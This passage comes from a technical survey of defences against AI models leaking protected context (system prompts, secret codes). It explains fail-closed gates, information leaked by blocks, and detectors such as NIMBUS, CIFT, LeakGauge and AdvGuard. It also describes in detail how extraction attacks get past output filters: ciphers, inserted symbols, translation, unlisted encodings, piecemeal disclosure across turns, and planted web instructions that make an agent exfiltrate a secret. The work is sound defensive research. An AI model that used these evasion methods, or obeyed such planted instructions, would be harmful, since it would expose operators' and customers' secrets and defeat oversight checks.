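A gate can crash, run out of time or receive text that it can't process. The operator has to decide in advance whether the application then sends the text anyway (failing open) or holds it back (failing closed). Failing open keeps the assistant running, but anyone who can make the gate fail can get past it, perhaps by making the model write an extremely long reply. If the gate fails closed, a fault in it can take the assistant offline.

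For protected context, the gate should normally fail closed. The monitor from Dong and colleagues does this, and when its rules call for different actions, it takes the strictest one. In their experiment, the scoring software found no protected value in the 11 unreadable responses because it found no tool call to search. A gate that treated "nothing to search" as "no match" would let such text through.

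The shop can keep part of the service running when one check fails. If the judge is unavailable, the string search may still work, and the application could answer general questions in sessions that contain no customer records. For everything else, it can show a fixed message and pass the customer to a member of staff. A gate can also fail silently, so the shop should regularly send a test string through it and confirm that the gate raises an alarm.

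### What an attacker learns from a block

A visible block gives an attacker information, as the PromptKeeper tests showed with guesses at the writing assistant's word limit. If the gate can only block or deliver a reply, each outcome gives at most one bit of information, as much as a fair coin toss.

Suppose an attacker knows that the refund code is "RF-" followed by four randomly chosen digits, which gives 10,000 possible codes. Thirteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹³ = 8,192 codes, and 14 can distinguish up to 16,384, so he needs at least 14 answers in the worst case to identify the code.

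14 answers are enough for him only if each one rules out about half the remaining codes. If every reply contains one guess and the gate reacts only to the correct code, the first answer gives him about 0.0015 bits of information on average, and he may need as many as 9,999 guesses. But a reply that contains many possible codes tests them all at once. The gate should therefore block any reply with more than a few code-like strings, whether or not the real one is among them.

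Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, give a more general formula. Let *K* be the number of equally likely values of the secret, *I* the number of bits that one response reveals about it, and ε the chance of failure that the attacker will accept. The number of queries *N* then satisfies

*N* ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*.

For the refund code, with *I* = 1 and ε = 0, the right-hand side is 12.3, so the attacker needs at least 13 queries. The exact count, 14, is higher because the formula gives only a lower bound. If each response reveals a tenth of a bit, the minimum rises to 123.

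The paper's main result is a simpler bound, *N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*, which doesn't depend on *K*. This bound can't be right for every secret. If one response states the answer to a yes-or-no question, then *I* = 1 and a single query is enough, but for ε = 0.01 the simpler bound requires seven. The version with *K* doesn't have this problem, so it is better for setting limits.

Kaneko and Baldwin also tested three kinds of attack, including system prompt extraction, on seven models. When attackers saw only the answer, they needed about a thousand queries to succeed. Seeing the model's token probabilities as well reduced this to about a hundred, and seeing its full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. For attacks that used each response to improve the next query, doubling the measured leakage roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attacks that only reworded a fixed request did not follow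 this pattern.

These experiments measured how much a response revealed about whether the attack would succeed, not how many bits of the secret it contained, so the shop can't use the results to calculate how quickly RF-7291 would leak. The results are still a good reason not to display reasoning or token probabilities in sessions with protected context.

The shop can reduce what each reaction reveals by giving uniform replies. If the gate, the model's own refusals and technical faults all produce the same message, an attacker can't easily tell which of them stopped his request, though he can still tell that something did. Regenerating the reply without the protected text, as PromptKeeper does, hides more. But a second draft takes extra time, and Kaneko and Baldwin mention response delays as another signal that attackers can use. Delaying every reply to match the slowest one would hide the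 difference, but ordinary customers would have to wait considerably longer.

A rate limit instead restricts how many reactions an attacker can collect. After *N* yes-or-no answers, his chance of naming the right code is at most 2^*N* / 10,000. Ten answers give him up to about a 10 percent chance, and five give him up to about 0.3 percent. The shop has to count across accounts as well as sessions, because an attacker with ten accounts and five answers on each gets 50 answers, far more than he needs. The checkout needs its own limit, since he can also try codes there. New accounts are easy to open, so the shop should also change the code regularly, which makes his earlier answers useless.

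## Disclosure in changed form or in pieces

A gate that searches for RF-7291 finds it only if those characters appear together in that order. The assistant can convey the code in many other forms, and what a gate can recognise depends on which features of the original each form preserves.

| Class | What it preserves | The refund code in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible encoding | Every character, once someone decodes it | 52 46 2D 37 32 39 31 |
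| Spelling or character changes | The text as a person reads it | RF-729l, which ends in a letter instead of a digit |
| Translation | The meaning, and most names and numbers | RF, sept, deux, neuf, un |
| Paraphrase or summary | The meaning, or only the main points | R and F, then seven thousand two hundred and ninety-one |
| Partial fact | One true statement about the secret | The code ends in 91 |
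| Pieces over several turns | Everything, once someone joins the pieces | RF-72 in one reply, 91 in a later one |

The numbers in the encoded version are the standard computer codes for the seven characters, so anyone can turn them back into the refund code. A partial fact reveals less, but knowing that the code ends in 91 still cuts the possibilities from 10,000 to 100. One reply can also combine several changes, such as translating the shop's instructions and then encoding the translation.

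The next table shows which matching methods can in principle recognise each class.

| Class | Normalised search | Shared runs or edit distance | Embeddings | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible encoding | Only after decoding | Only after decoding | Only after decoding | If it can decode the format |
| Spelling or character changes | If its rules undo the change | If most words stay intact | Often | Yes |
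| Translation | Only names, codes and numbers that stay the same | Only after translation | If the embedding model knows the language | If it knows the language |
| Paraphrase or summary | No | Only light rewording | Yes | Yes |
| Partial fact | Only if the operator lists the fact separately | No | Rarely | If its criteria name the fact |
| Pieces over several turns | Only on the joined replies | Only on the joined replies | Only on the joined replies | If it sees the earlier replies |

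A method that can recognise a class of disclosure in principle may still miss many cases. A judge that can decode a format might miss a short encoded string in a long reply. A canary is unlikely to help with reworded text, since in the tests of Vigil and Rebuff, GPT-3.5 Turbo left out the canary string even when it copied its instructions word for word.

### The five-word filter

Zhang and colleagues ran the best-known test of an output gate against changed text in 2023. They first measured how many prompts they could extract without a filter, using three test sets: 500 task instructions written by a language model, 200 opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and shared online, and 153 role descriptions from a public list of ChatGPT prompts. They sent each model 105 extraction requests per prompt, or 15 for GPT-4 to save money. A small trained model then picked the reply that agreed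 best with the others, on the theory that a model is unlikely to invent the same prompt repeatedly.

The filter compared each reply with the secret prompt and returned an empty reply if they shared any run of five words. With the filter in place, the original requests never succeeded on any of the three models that the team reported. The team then changed its requests, asking three other models to disguise their output by putting a symbol between words or applying a simple cipher.

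The table gives averages over the three test sets. In each pair, the first figure is for exact matches and the second is for the team's looser test, which requires 90 percent of the tokens. A dash means the team reported no result.

| Model | No filter | Filter, original requests | Filter, disguised output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 48.7 / 67.9% | – | 0.0 / 0.1% |
| Vicuna 1.3 7B | 68.0 / 94.5% | – | – |
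| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 53.8 / 83.5% | – | – |
| Vicuna 1.3 13B | 74.1 / 93.3% | – | – |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B | 42.5 / 94.2% | 0% | – |
| Vicuna 1.3 33B | 69.0 / 93.5% | – | 17.4 / 35.2% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 44.6 / 87.0% | – | – |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 51.5 / 92.3% | – | – |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 59.6 / 95.2% | – | 34.2 / 72.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7 / 87.5% | 0% | – |
| GPT-4 | 63.3 / 86.0% | 0% | – |

The filter stopped nearly everything on Alpaca, the smallest of the three models in the last column, and little on Llama-2-chat 70B, the largest. Zhang and colleagues think this is because more capable models are better at following instructions to disguise their output. They expect filters to get weaker as models improve, and conclude that "prompts are not secrets".

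The 72 percent figure is weaker evidence about output gates in general than it seems. None of the three models could apply the cipher properly, so most of the successes came from putting symbols between words. A gate that removed symbols before matching would have found the five-word runs.

The team's evidence from commercial chatbots is harder to answer because it involves translated prompts, which removing symbols does not block. A request for Bing Chat's prompt failed in English, probably because a filter blocked the copy, but the same request worked through Japanese. Translations from Claude 3 Sonnet agreed with one another and closely matched an already public version of its prompt, except that they lacked three sentences and added one.

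### What later tests add

*Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* gives evidence that models disclose text in one form after refusing it in another. The researchers wrote 80 system instructions and kept the 46 that all seven models withheld when asked directly. When they asked for the same content in structured formats, such as configuration files, more than 70 percent of attempts succeeded, and the rate exceeded 90 percent for some formats. Character-level changes worked less often.

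That study tested the models' refusals without an output gate. A configuration file often keeps the original words and only adds labels and punctuation, so the formats that worked best against refusals may be among the easiest for a normalised search to catch. The exception is a file that breaks a sentence into fields. If the assistant lists the refund rule's limit of 80 and delay of 10 as separate values, little of the rule's wording survives.

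Serpa and colleagues found that changing the language of a conversation can also weaken a refusal. Of their 300 successful extractions, 170 involved a language other than English, most often French. The study was not designed to compare languages, and the attackers may have tried French more often, so these counts don't show that French works better than English. A string search for the secret code would still have stopped all 300 extractions, because the researchers counted an extraction only if the model printed the code exactly.

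In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter for known secret values let none of them through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. This is the strongest result in favour of filters. The paper gives three reasons for it: the filter works the same way whatever the attacker has persuaded the model to do, it always makes the same decision about the same reply, and it has only a short list of values to look for. An input filter, by contrast, has to anticipate every way an attacker might ask for the secret.

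How much a zero like this means depends on how the researchers count leaks. If they count only replies that contain the secret verbatim, a filter that blocks those replies will score zero by definition. Rahman and Kim (2026) acknowledge this about some of their own results in *The Framing Gap*.

The apparent conflict with Zhang and colleagues comes partly from differences in what the operator wants to protect. A system prompt is valuable for its meaning, which survives translation and summary. *PSM* (2025), which uses the five-word filter as a baseline, also notes that such filters miss translations and summaries. A refund code is useful only if every character is right, so a gate has far fewer forms to look for, though still more than one.

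### Decode, then match again

The obvious reply to a disguised leak is to undo the disguise. A gate can do this in four steps:

1. Decode any part of the reply that fits a known format.
2. Normalise the characters by removing separators and invisible characters and replacing look-alike letters.
3. Translate the reply into the language of the protected text.
4. Match every resulting version, as well as the original, against the protected text.

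Each step has a drawback. A model might encode text twice, so the gate has to decode repeatedly, up to a fixed limit that stops an attacker from keeping it busy indefinitely. Treating the letter l as the digit 1 catches RF-729l but also makes harmless strings more likely to match. Translation takes another model call and rarely restores the original wording. The gate can search a translated reply for names and numbers, but it needs a looser method, such as edit distance or embeddings, to find whole instructions.

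Rahman and Kim tested decoding on a GPT-4o agent. The agent held a secret value and read a web page with a planted instruction to send that value to an outside server. They ran 20 trials for each of nine forms of the secret. Their decoder covered six of these forms, including plain text, and they deliberately left out the other three.

| Forms of the secret | Leaks, no gate | Leaks, literal search | Leaks, decode and search |
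|---|---|---|---|
| Six that the decoder covers | 56.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Three that it does not cover | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The literal search stopped only the eight leaks in plain text. Decoding stopped all leaks in the forms on its list and no others. All 20 leaks in the second row came from one encoding, which got through every time. The agent never leaked through the other two encodings, even without a gate. An attacker would presumably use the encoding that works, so 100 percent is the more relevant figure for an attack.

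A list of forbidden forms in the model's instructions has the same weakness. Rahman and Kim also planted text that presented the secret as a routine technical value. The agent leaked the secret in none of 120 trials when the instructions named several kinds of disclosure and added "in any form", but in 39 of 80 trials when they left out that phrase.

### Why the list is never complete

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, offer a proof that no gate can rule out every disguise by examining the output alone. They had harmful content in mind, but the argument also works for secrets:

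1. Suppose the gate permits some replies and forbids others.
2. Match each reply in a group of forbidden ones with a different permitted reply. This pairing is a reversible code.
3. A user who knows the pairing can have the model send the permitted reply in place of its forbidden partner.
4. The gate doesn't know which pairings the user knows, so it can't tell whether a permitted reply is standing in for a forbidden one.

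The sentence "Your parcel arrives on Friday" could be code for the secret RF-7291. Any other reply could be too, so a gate that must stop every disguised leak has to block every reply.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any pairing the user describes. Real models make mistakes, although Glukhov and colleagues note that a model with a code interpreter could avoid many of them. The user also has to explain the pairing to the model, and a check on incoming text may detect the explanation. Rahman and Kim had a second model look for planted instructions to disclose a secret, and it flagged all 30 pages that used the encodings their decoder did not cover. But they had written its prompt for this kind of attack, so it would probably do less well against an unfamiliar one.

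The theorem also concerns certainty, but a shop can benefit from a gate that stops most leaks. The theorem shows that if the shop tests ten encodings and finds no leaks, it can't conclude that an eleventh wouldn't leak anything either.

The shop could instead list what its assistant is allowed to send. The assistant rarely needs to send a customer a long string that is neither readable text nor a tracking number, so the gate could block any such string without knowing how to decode it. This would catch many unfamiliar encodings but not a translation or a paraphrase. Glukhov and colleagues describe a stricter version in which the application sends only replies from an approved set, which makes it considerably less useful. Even then, the choice between two approved replies can reveal something, just as other ordinary answers can let someone infer a secret.

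### The cost of a looser match

Comparing meanings avoids having to list every possible rewording, but it requires a similarity threshold. The operator has to set this threshold low to catch summaries, because they keep less of the original than a full paraphrase does.

Suppose embedding scores average 0.80 for paraphrases of the refund rule, 0.65 for short summaries of it and 0.50 for harmless replies. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10.

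| Alarm threshold | Paraphrases caught | Summaries caught | Harmless replies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 69% | 16% | 0.6% |
| 0.60 | 98% | 69% | 16% |

Lowering the threshold catches most of the summaries but blocks about 25 times as many harmless replies. Most of those false alarms would affect customers asking for refunds, because the answers they need resemble the refund rule.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) deliberately accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer leaks. Its gate compares the reply with the system prompt by cosine similarity and uses a cautious threshold. That may be reasonable for a chatbot whose instructions are valuable and rarely come up in its answers, but the shop's assistant regularly has to explain its refund rules, so the same threshold could block legitimate replies.

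Even a low threshold can miss an encoded reply. The embedding model receives only unfamiliar strings, so the reply may score low on any embedding measure, and the gate has to decode it as well.

### Pieces that look harmless

A gate that checks each reply separately can miss a secret disclosed in parts over several replies. Suppose the shop's gate blocks any reply that shares a run of eight words with the refund rule. An attacker who gets seven words at a time has 21 of the rule's 22 words after three replies that the gate doesn't block.

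The gate could record the session and count how much of the rule has appeared. After the third reply, the count would be 21 of 22. But this works only for pieces that keep the original wording. The count would also rise during an honest conversation, since the harmless answer about a late parcel contains seven words of the rule in a row.

Glukhov and colleagues describe a version of this attack that uses what they call mosaic prompts. The user asks for several permitted pieces, each in a separate conversation, and then combines them. A gate can't prevent this by judging each piece more accurately, because each piece is harmless on its own.

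*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) simulates attacks of this kind on an office assistant with access to private documents. It reports that about *n* yes-or-no answers recovered a secret of *n* bits more than 99 percent of the time. This is the expected result if every answer is truthful and halves the remaining possibilities, so it provides little evidence of how often a real assistant would cooperate.

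In another simulation, the attacker reconstructed a 500-word report with 90 percent accuracy in 20 turns, an average of more than 22 words per turn. If the assistant had copied those words directly, an ordinary search for word sequences shared with the report might have caught many of the replies. Slow extraction is therefore most dangerous for short secrets and reworded text.

### Watching the questions

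A system can also look for divided extraction in what the user asks. Nayan and colleagues built a detector called AdvGuard that reads the user's messages and never sees the replies or the protected text. It checks each message in three stages:

1. A trained classifier blocks messages that are plainly extraction attempts.
2. AdvGuard compares the embedding of any other message with those of earlier messages and links it to the most similar one, if the similarity is high enough. Related questions gradually form a cluster.
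3. If a cluster has unusually high total similarity, a neural network examines the pattern of links and decides whether it looks like extraction or an ordinary conversation.

The third stage exists because honest users also ask similar questions in a row, for example when they want a text rewritten several times. Across four families of attack and five kinds of harmless traffic, AdvGuard detected 91 to 100 percent of attacks with a false positive rate of at most 3.4 percent. With AdvGuard in place, two automated attacks that adjust their requests after each response extracted at most 1 percent of prompts exactly, and at most 9 percent by a looser measure based on matching substrings.

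These results are strong for attacks that ask a series of similar questions, but Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that an iterative attack need not work that way. Their threat model also excludes attackers who spread requests over several accounts or sessions, and instructions that arrive through a document or tool, so it wouldn't cover the seller who plants text in the shop's returns page. Because AdvGuard doesn't process the replies, it can't measure how much has already leaked.

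### NIMBUS

Chauhan and Revankar try to estimate that amount with NIMBUS, a monitor that gives each reply a leakage score and keeps a running total for the conversation. NIMBUS is part of the same prototype as their honeytoken generator and a detector that reads the model's internal activations.

Ideally, the monitor would enforce this limit over a conversation of *T* turns:

Σₜ *I*(*Y*ₜ; *C* | earlier replies, user's messages so far) ≤ *B*.

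*C* is the secret context, *Y*ₜ is the reply at turn *t*, and *B* is the budget in bits. Each term is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much the new reply reveals about the secret beyond what earlier turns revealed, so repeating a known digit adds nothing. The terms add up to the total that the replies reveal, by the chain rule of information theory, however the attacker divides that total across turns. Kaneko and Baldwin use the same rule to show that *N* replies can reveal at most *N* times the largest amount a single reply can reveal.

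Suppose an attacker gets the four random digits of the refund code one at a time. Each digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. With a budget of 10 bits, the total runs as follows:

| Digits in the replies so far | Total | NIMBUS's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 bits | Delivers the reply |
| 2 | 6.64 bits | Delivers the reply |
| 3 | 9.97 bits | Removes the high-scoring tokens, because the total is above 90 percent of the budget |
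| 4 | 13.29 bits | Blocks the reply, because the total is over the budget |

If the removal works, the attacker still knows two digits and has 100 codes left to try. The shop might want a smaller budget, since an attacker who learns 10 bits in some other way has only about 10 codes left.

### The learned estimate

Nobody can calculate the ideal sum for a real conversation. It would require the probability of every possible reply under every possible secret. NIMBUS uses a trained network, called a critic, that rates how well a reply fits a given context. For each reply, the critic rates the real secret context and 16 decoys. A softmax turns the ratings into shares that add up to one. If *p* is the share that goes to the real context, the score is

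*Î*ₜ = log₂(17) + log₂(*p*) = log₂(17*p*).

If the reply gives the critic no clue, all 17 contexts get equal shares and the score is zero. If the real context gets half the total, the score is about 3.09 bits. Since *p* can't exceed 1, the score can't exceed log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits.

A reply that contains the whole refund code reveals 13.29 bits, but NIMBUS can count at most 4.09 of them, so the running total could stay well below 10 even after the entire code had leaked. Adding decoys would raise this limit only slowly, and reaching 13.29 bits would take about 10,000 contexts for every reply. Chauhan and Revankar rely on other parts of their system, such as canaries and text search, to catch large single leaks.

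A total below the ceiling doesn't guarantee that the true leak is below it. The score comes from InfoNCE, which estimates a lower bound on mutual information, but enforcing a budget requires an upper bound. If the lower bound is 6 bits, the true leak could be 6 bits or 60. The critic may also miss an encoding that was absent from its training and score the reply near zero. Chauhan and Revankar therefore call the result a leakage score and do not claim that it enforces a hard limit. They say a formal guarantee would need a conservative upper estimate or a separate, verified system that tracks where information goes.

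If a reply fits the decoys better than the real context, *p* falls below 1/17 and the score becomes negative. Unless the software sets negative scores to zero, a few misleading replies could cancel part of an earlier leak's score in a running total.

### The test with 50 conversations

Chauhan and Revankar built 50 artificial conversations of 20 turns each. In each conversation, four to eight turns (6.1 on average) were attempts to extract a small part of a credential. They compared NIMBUS, with a budget of 10 bits, to three detectors that keep no running total.

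| Method | Attacks detected | False blocks | Average turn of detection | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substring search | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Honeytokens | 0.06 | 0.00 | – | 1.00 |
| LlamaGuard, one turn at a time | 0.12 | 0.04 | 18 | 0.96 |
| NIMBUS | 0.90 | 0.00 | 9 | 1.00 |

Substring search found nothing because no single reply contained a whole credential. NIMBUS caught 45 of the 50 attacks, on average at turn 9. If the attack turns were spread evenly, two or three would have occurred by then, so some of the secret would usually have leaked before NIMBUS detected the attack.

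Chance is very unlikely to explain a difference this large. NIMBUS's exact detection rate is less certain, since 45 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 79 to 96 percent, even for conversations like these. The researchers also wrote the conversations, and real attackers may divide a secret differently. Because the other detectors kept no record of earlier replies, the test doesn't show that a learned score is better than searching the joined text of the session.

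The test recorded no false blocks, but every conversation in it contained an attack, so it provides little evidence about long conversations that are entirely harmless. Errors in scoring ordinary replies would add up in a running total. If the critic gave each harmless reply an average of 0.1 bits, a customer would use up a 10-bit budget after 100 replies without learning anything secret. Chauhan and Revankar found that a smaller budget catches more attacks but may block more harmless replies.

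### Short sessions and fresh starts

In the conversations that NIMBUS missed, most of the attack turns came early and the conversation ended before the total reached the threshold. This follows from the design's ceiling of 4.09 bits per turn. Two replies can't add up to 9 bits, so an attacker who stops after two successful turns never triggers an intervention at that budget.

Two studies of conversations between AI agents suggest that early leaks are common. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), which covered conversations of up to 20 turns, 62 percent of new disclosures occurred between turns 1 and 3, and later turns added little. About 26 percent of turns that asked an agent to confirm a value disclosed it, compared with at most 2.7 percent for any other kind of turn. *Loose Lips* (2026) found that the leakage rate peaked in the first one or two turns for almost every model, and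 that extending a conversation from one turn to six hardly changed the total.

Both results suggest that a running total would catch many ordinary leaks too late, so the gate still needs a check that can stop the first reply. They don't show that slow extraction is rare among determined attackers, who may spread out their requests because a gate is in place.

An attacker can also start a new session. NIMBUS tracks one conversation, so the total resets to zero while the attacker keeps what he has learned. Chauhan and Revankar say the application would have to store the total across sessions. For the friend's address, the shop could keep one total for each order, covering every session that loads the record. The refund code is harder to protect because it appears in every session. An attacker could easily evade a total for each account by opening a second account, and a single total for all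 customers would slowly fill up with small scores from honest conversations until the gate blocked everyone.

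## Detecting a leak without relying on the response's wording

An attacker can disguise a secret in the reply, but still has to get the model to use it. Some detectors look for signs of this before the model writes anything, by examining its internal state, the probabilities it gives to a test sentence, or the pattern of the user's questions. Encoding or paraphrasing the secret in the reply can't hide these signs. But these detectors judge only the request and don't check what the model then discloses.

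### The model's internal state

Chauhan and Revankar built a detector called CIFT for the same prototype as NIMBUS, their running total of leakage. CIFT reads the hidden states (the vectors each layer holds for the tokens) in the last quarter of the model's layers, which is eight layers in the version the paper describes.

The obvious place to look is the secret itself, but that doesn't work. A language model computes each token's state from that token and the ones before it. In the shop's session, RF-7291 comes before the user's message, so its state is exactly the same whether the user asks about a parcel or tries to steal the code. CIFT instead reads two positions that come after both the secret and the request: the last token of the prompt and the point where the model is about to choose its first output token. It then works as follows:

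1. For each layer, CIFT averages the states at the two positions into one vector, *z*.
2. It compares *z* with a baseline from 500 harmless prompts of the same kind. The baseline records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every number in the vector.
3. It calculates the distance from the baseline, *D* = √(Σⱼ (*z*ⱼ − μⱼ)² / (σⱼ² + 0.001)). The small constant prevents division by a number close to zero.
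4. It weights the eight distances, one per layer, and passes them to a small neural network trained on harmless prompts and attacks.
5. If the network flags the prompt, the application can stop before the model writes anything.

If a vector had only three numbers, and a new prompt moved them by 3, 2 and 0 standard deviations, the distance would be √13, or about 3.6. The full version of this measure, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for correlations between the numbers, but the researchers left those out because 500 prompts were too few to estimate them reliably. The distance measures how unusual a state is but not in what way, so an odd but harmless request might also score high.

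On new prompts for Qwen-7B, CIFT reached an AUROC of 0.998 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.90 for embeddings, 0.80 for fuzzy matching and 0.73 for substring search. It flagged 1.5 percent of harmless prompts.

Another test used disguises that the researchers had kept out of CIFT's training. They covered ten types, including standard encodings, look-alike characters, paraphrase, reversed text and slow release over several turns. The text detectors performed worse on several of them, while CIFT's results stayed stable.

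Part of CIFT's lead over substring search may come from how the tests count failed attacks. CIFT learns to separate harmless prompts from attempts to get a credential, so it can correctly flag an attempt even when the model refuses. The refusal contains no credential for a substring search to find. If the tests counted every attempt as an attack, they penalized the substring search for letting a harmless refusal through.

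CIFT's score was also not near-perfect in every test. In the first comparison, its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are real, was 0.990, so its recall was at least 98 percent. On the mix of public benchmarks that the researchers used for their whole prototype, CIFT caught 88 percent of attacks at the same false positive rate, still far more than the 55 percent their ordinary output filter caught.

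Chauhan and Revankar describe these as laboratory results. They knew where they had put each credential and used that knowledge to choose which positions to read. They did not test whether a detector trained on one model works on another, and they left out credentials that a model puts into tool calls. They also warn that such high scores need independent replication, with checks that the test data did not reveal the answers.

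### The probability of a test sentence

Software for running language models often doesn't give access to hidden states, but some of it does report token probabilities. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, use these in a detector called LeakGauge. It adds a short test sentence after the input, as if the model were about to say it, and measures how likely the model finds each token. If *x* is the input and *z* the test sentence, the measurement for token *t* is

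ℓₜ = log P(*z*ₜ | *x*, *z*₁ … *z*ₜ₋₁).

A small neural network turns these values into a risk score. The model doesn't have to generate the test sentence, because it can process all the tokens in one pass. The sentence comes after the input, so it doesn't change the model's calculations for the input. If the score is low, the application removes the sentence and reuses those calculations for the real reply. By contrast, the likelihood test in PromptKeeper, from Jiang and colleagues, can run only after the reply is finished.

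The team compared two kinds of test sentence, which it calls gauges. The Exact gauge is the first 20 tokens of the protected text, so it measures how likely the model is to recite that text. The Behavior gauge is a statement that the model is about to leak the protected text, and it contains none of that text. For system prompts, the statement is "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt." For retrieved documents, it mentions the documents instead of the system prompt.

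The tests covered eleven open models, from 8 billion parameters to the 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3. The attacks were built from 83 templates. Some were direct requests for the text, and others hid the request inside an ordinary-looking task. The table gives the AUROC range across the models when both the attack and the protected text were new to the detector. For comparison, the last row uses the probabilities of the last 20 input tokens instead of a gauge.

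| Tokens measured | System prompts | Retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior gauge | 0.944–0.991 | 0.965–0.999 |
| Exact gauge | 0.813–0.962 | 0.830–0.979 |
| End of the input, no gauge | 0.545–0.887 | 0.551–0.982 |

The version without a gauge scored at least 0.939 on familiar attacks against system prompts but much lower on new attacks, which suggests that it had mostly learned the wording of the old ones. Replacing the Behavior gauge with a sentence about a weekend trip lowered the AUROC on new system prompt attacks by 0.178 on average, so the gauge's meaning matters too.

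To see whether the detector could handle changes of wording, the team trained it on attacks that asked for exact copies and then tested it on attacks that asked for the meaning, such as a translation. On new attacks and new prompts, the Behavior gauge averaged 0.939 and the Exact gauge 0.829, but the Behavior gauge scored only about 0.78 on Qwen3.5-27B and 0.79 on Gemma-4-31B. Training on attacks that asked for the meaning raised the Behavior gauge's average to 0.995, so an operator should include them in training.

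The team also looked for a link between the risk score and actual leaks. In Llama-3.1-8B, it took the average difference between the hidden states of successful and failed attacks as a direction. Shifting the model's state in that direction generally raised both the risk score and the amount of protected text in the replies, and shifting it the other way lowered both. This suggests that the score depends on more than the request's wording, though the shift could have affected the score and the replies separately.

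For a practical comparison, the researchers trained or configured the detectors on one collection of attacks and tested them on another, again with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector | What it reads | Attacks caught at a 5% false positive rate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2, retrained | The user's text | 85.4% | 5 ms |
| Attention-Tracker | Attention weights | 93.1% | 46 ms |
| I'vDtL | Hidden states | 94.7% | 71 ms |
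| LeakGauge | Probabilities of a test sentence | 96.3% | 10 ms |

I'vDtL and LeakGauge are about equally accurate, with I'vDtL scoring slightly higher on F1. I'vDtL's delay is longer mainly because the serving software didn't expose hidden states, so the team had to run a second copy of the model to get them. CIFT reads hidden states while the model processes the prompt and added only about 1 ms in its own tests. A language model acting as judge took more than two seconds, including the time to reach it over the internet.

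LeakGauge sometimes flags ordinary requests as attacks. The team wrote 550 harmless requests that resembled extraction attempts, such as a request to split an email into numbered paragraphs without changing a word. With the Behavior gauge, LeakGauge flagged 5.6 percent of them on Llama-3.1-8B and 22.2 percent on GLM-5.2. A gauge stating that the user wants the system prompt reduced the rate on GLM-5.2 to 9.6 percent but raised it to 8.9 percent on Llama. It also caught more attacks on both models. Operators should therefore test several gauges on their own models, using requests from their own customers.

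### The pattern of questions

AdvGuard, the detector from Nayan and colleagues that groups similar questions into clusters, doesn't need any information from the model. Its first stage uses a small language model, DeBERTa, to give each message a risk score from 0 to 1, and AdvGuard blocks any message above 0.8. On its own, this stage caught at least 95 percent of attacks in five test sets. When the researchers mixed attacks into everyday conversations, it caught only 69 percent, because many of the messages looked harmless individually.

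The later stages work on the clusters. The researchers used 10,000 harmless messages to set how similar two messages must be to be linked. AdvGuard checks the total similarity of a cluster's links only once the cluster has 30 messages.

The total similarity doesn't show how the messages are connected. If four links with a similarity of 0.8 each join a user's five messages, the total is 3.2 whether each message reworks the one before it, forming a chain, or four messages are variations on the same original, forming a star. To compare such shapes, AdvGuard redraws the cluster so that every link becomes a point, and two points are joined if their links share a message. A chain remains a chain, but the points from a star are all joined to one another. The neural network in the last stage then classifies the redrawn cluster. Neither shape is suspicious in itself, so the network has to learn from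 examples which clusters are suspicious.

The researchers tested AdvGuard on four families of attack:

- the extraction requests from Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's 2023 study;
- PLeak, which optimises the wording of its requests;
- LeakAgent, which trains an agent to find requests that work;
- PromptFuzz, which makes many small changes to known attacks.

The evaluation mixed each family of attacks with about nine harmless messages per attack. These were maths problems, sentences for sentiment analysis, reading questions, general instructions and the harmless part of a jailbreak dataset. AdvGuard's advantage was greatest on LeakAgent, where it caught at least 94 percent of attacks, compared with about 35 percent for PromptGuard and 72 percent for LLM Guard.

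AdvGuard's false positive rate of at most 3.4 percent was measured on these mixtures, which consist mostly of separate questions, whereas a shop's customer may ask about the same parcel six times. The test on three collections of multi-turn conversations is a better guide. There, AdvGuard flagged 1.3 to 3.4 percent of harmless messages and caught every attack.

The researchers compared leakage under several defences by running the PLeak and LeakAgent attacks against GPT-2, Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The ranges cover both attacks and all four models.

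| Defence | Prompts recovered exactly | Prompts found within the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73–0.95 | 0.74–0.98 |
| Output filter | 0.00–0.19 | 0.09–0.33 |
| PromptKeeper | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.03 |
| AdvGuard | 0.00–0.01 | 0.01–0.09 |

PromptKeeper did slightly better, but AdvGuard came close without access to the protected text or the replies. But the models are old, and newer ones may leak after fewer requests. This matters because clusters form slowly. In one test, the cluster stages caught 98 percent of attack messages when they waited for 30 messages, but only 62 percent when they waited for 10. Only the first stage could have stopped an attacker who gets the prompt with his first question.

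### A model that only repeats

*Proxy Barrier* (Ribeiro, Brito et al., 2025) tests each message on a second model, the proxy, before the main model receives it. The proxy's only task is to repeat the user's message word for word. If the message makes the proxy do something else, the application assumes the message would also manipulate the main model and blocks the message. The proxy's output counts as a repetition if it scores at least 0.95 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the text matches in the same order. The proxy receives the whole conversation because an attacker might set up a trick in one message and trigger it in another.

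The team paired 1,000 system prompts with 200 extraction requests, half of which asked for disguised output. After each attempt, it politely repeated the request. The table shows results with the same model as both proxy and assistant. The last column compares replies to harmless questions with and without the defence, where 1 means no change.

| Model | Exact leaks, no defence | Exact leaks, Proxy Barrier | Similarity of harmless replies |
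|---|---|---|---|
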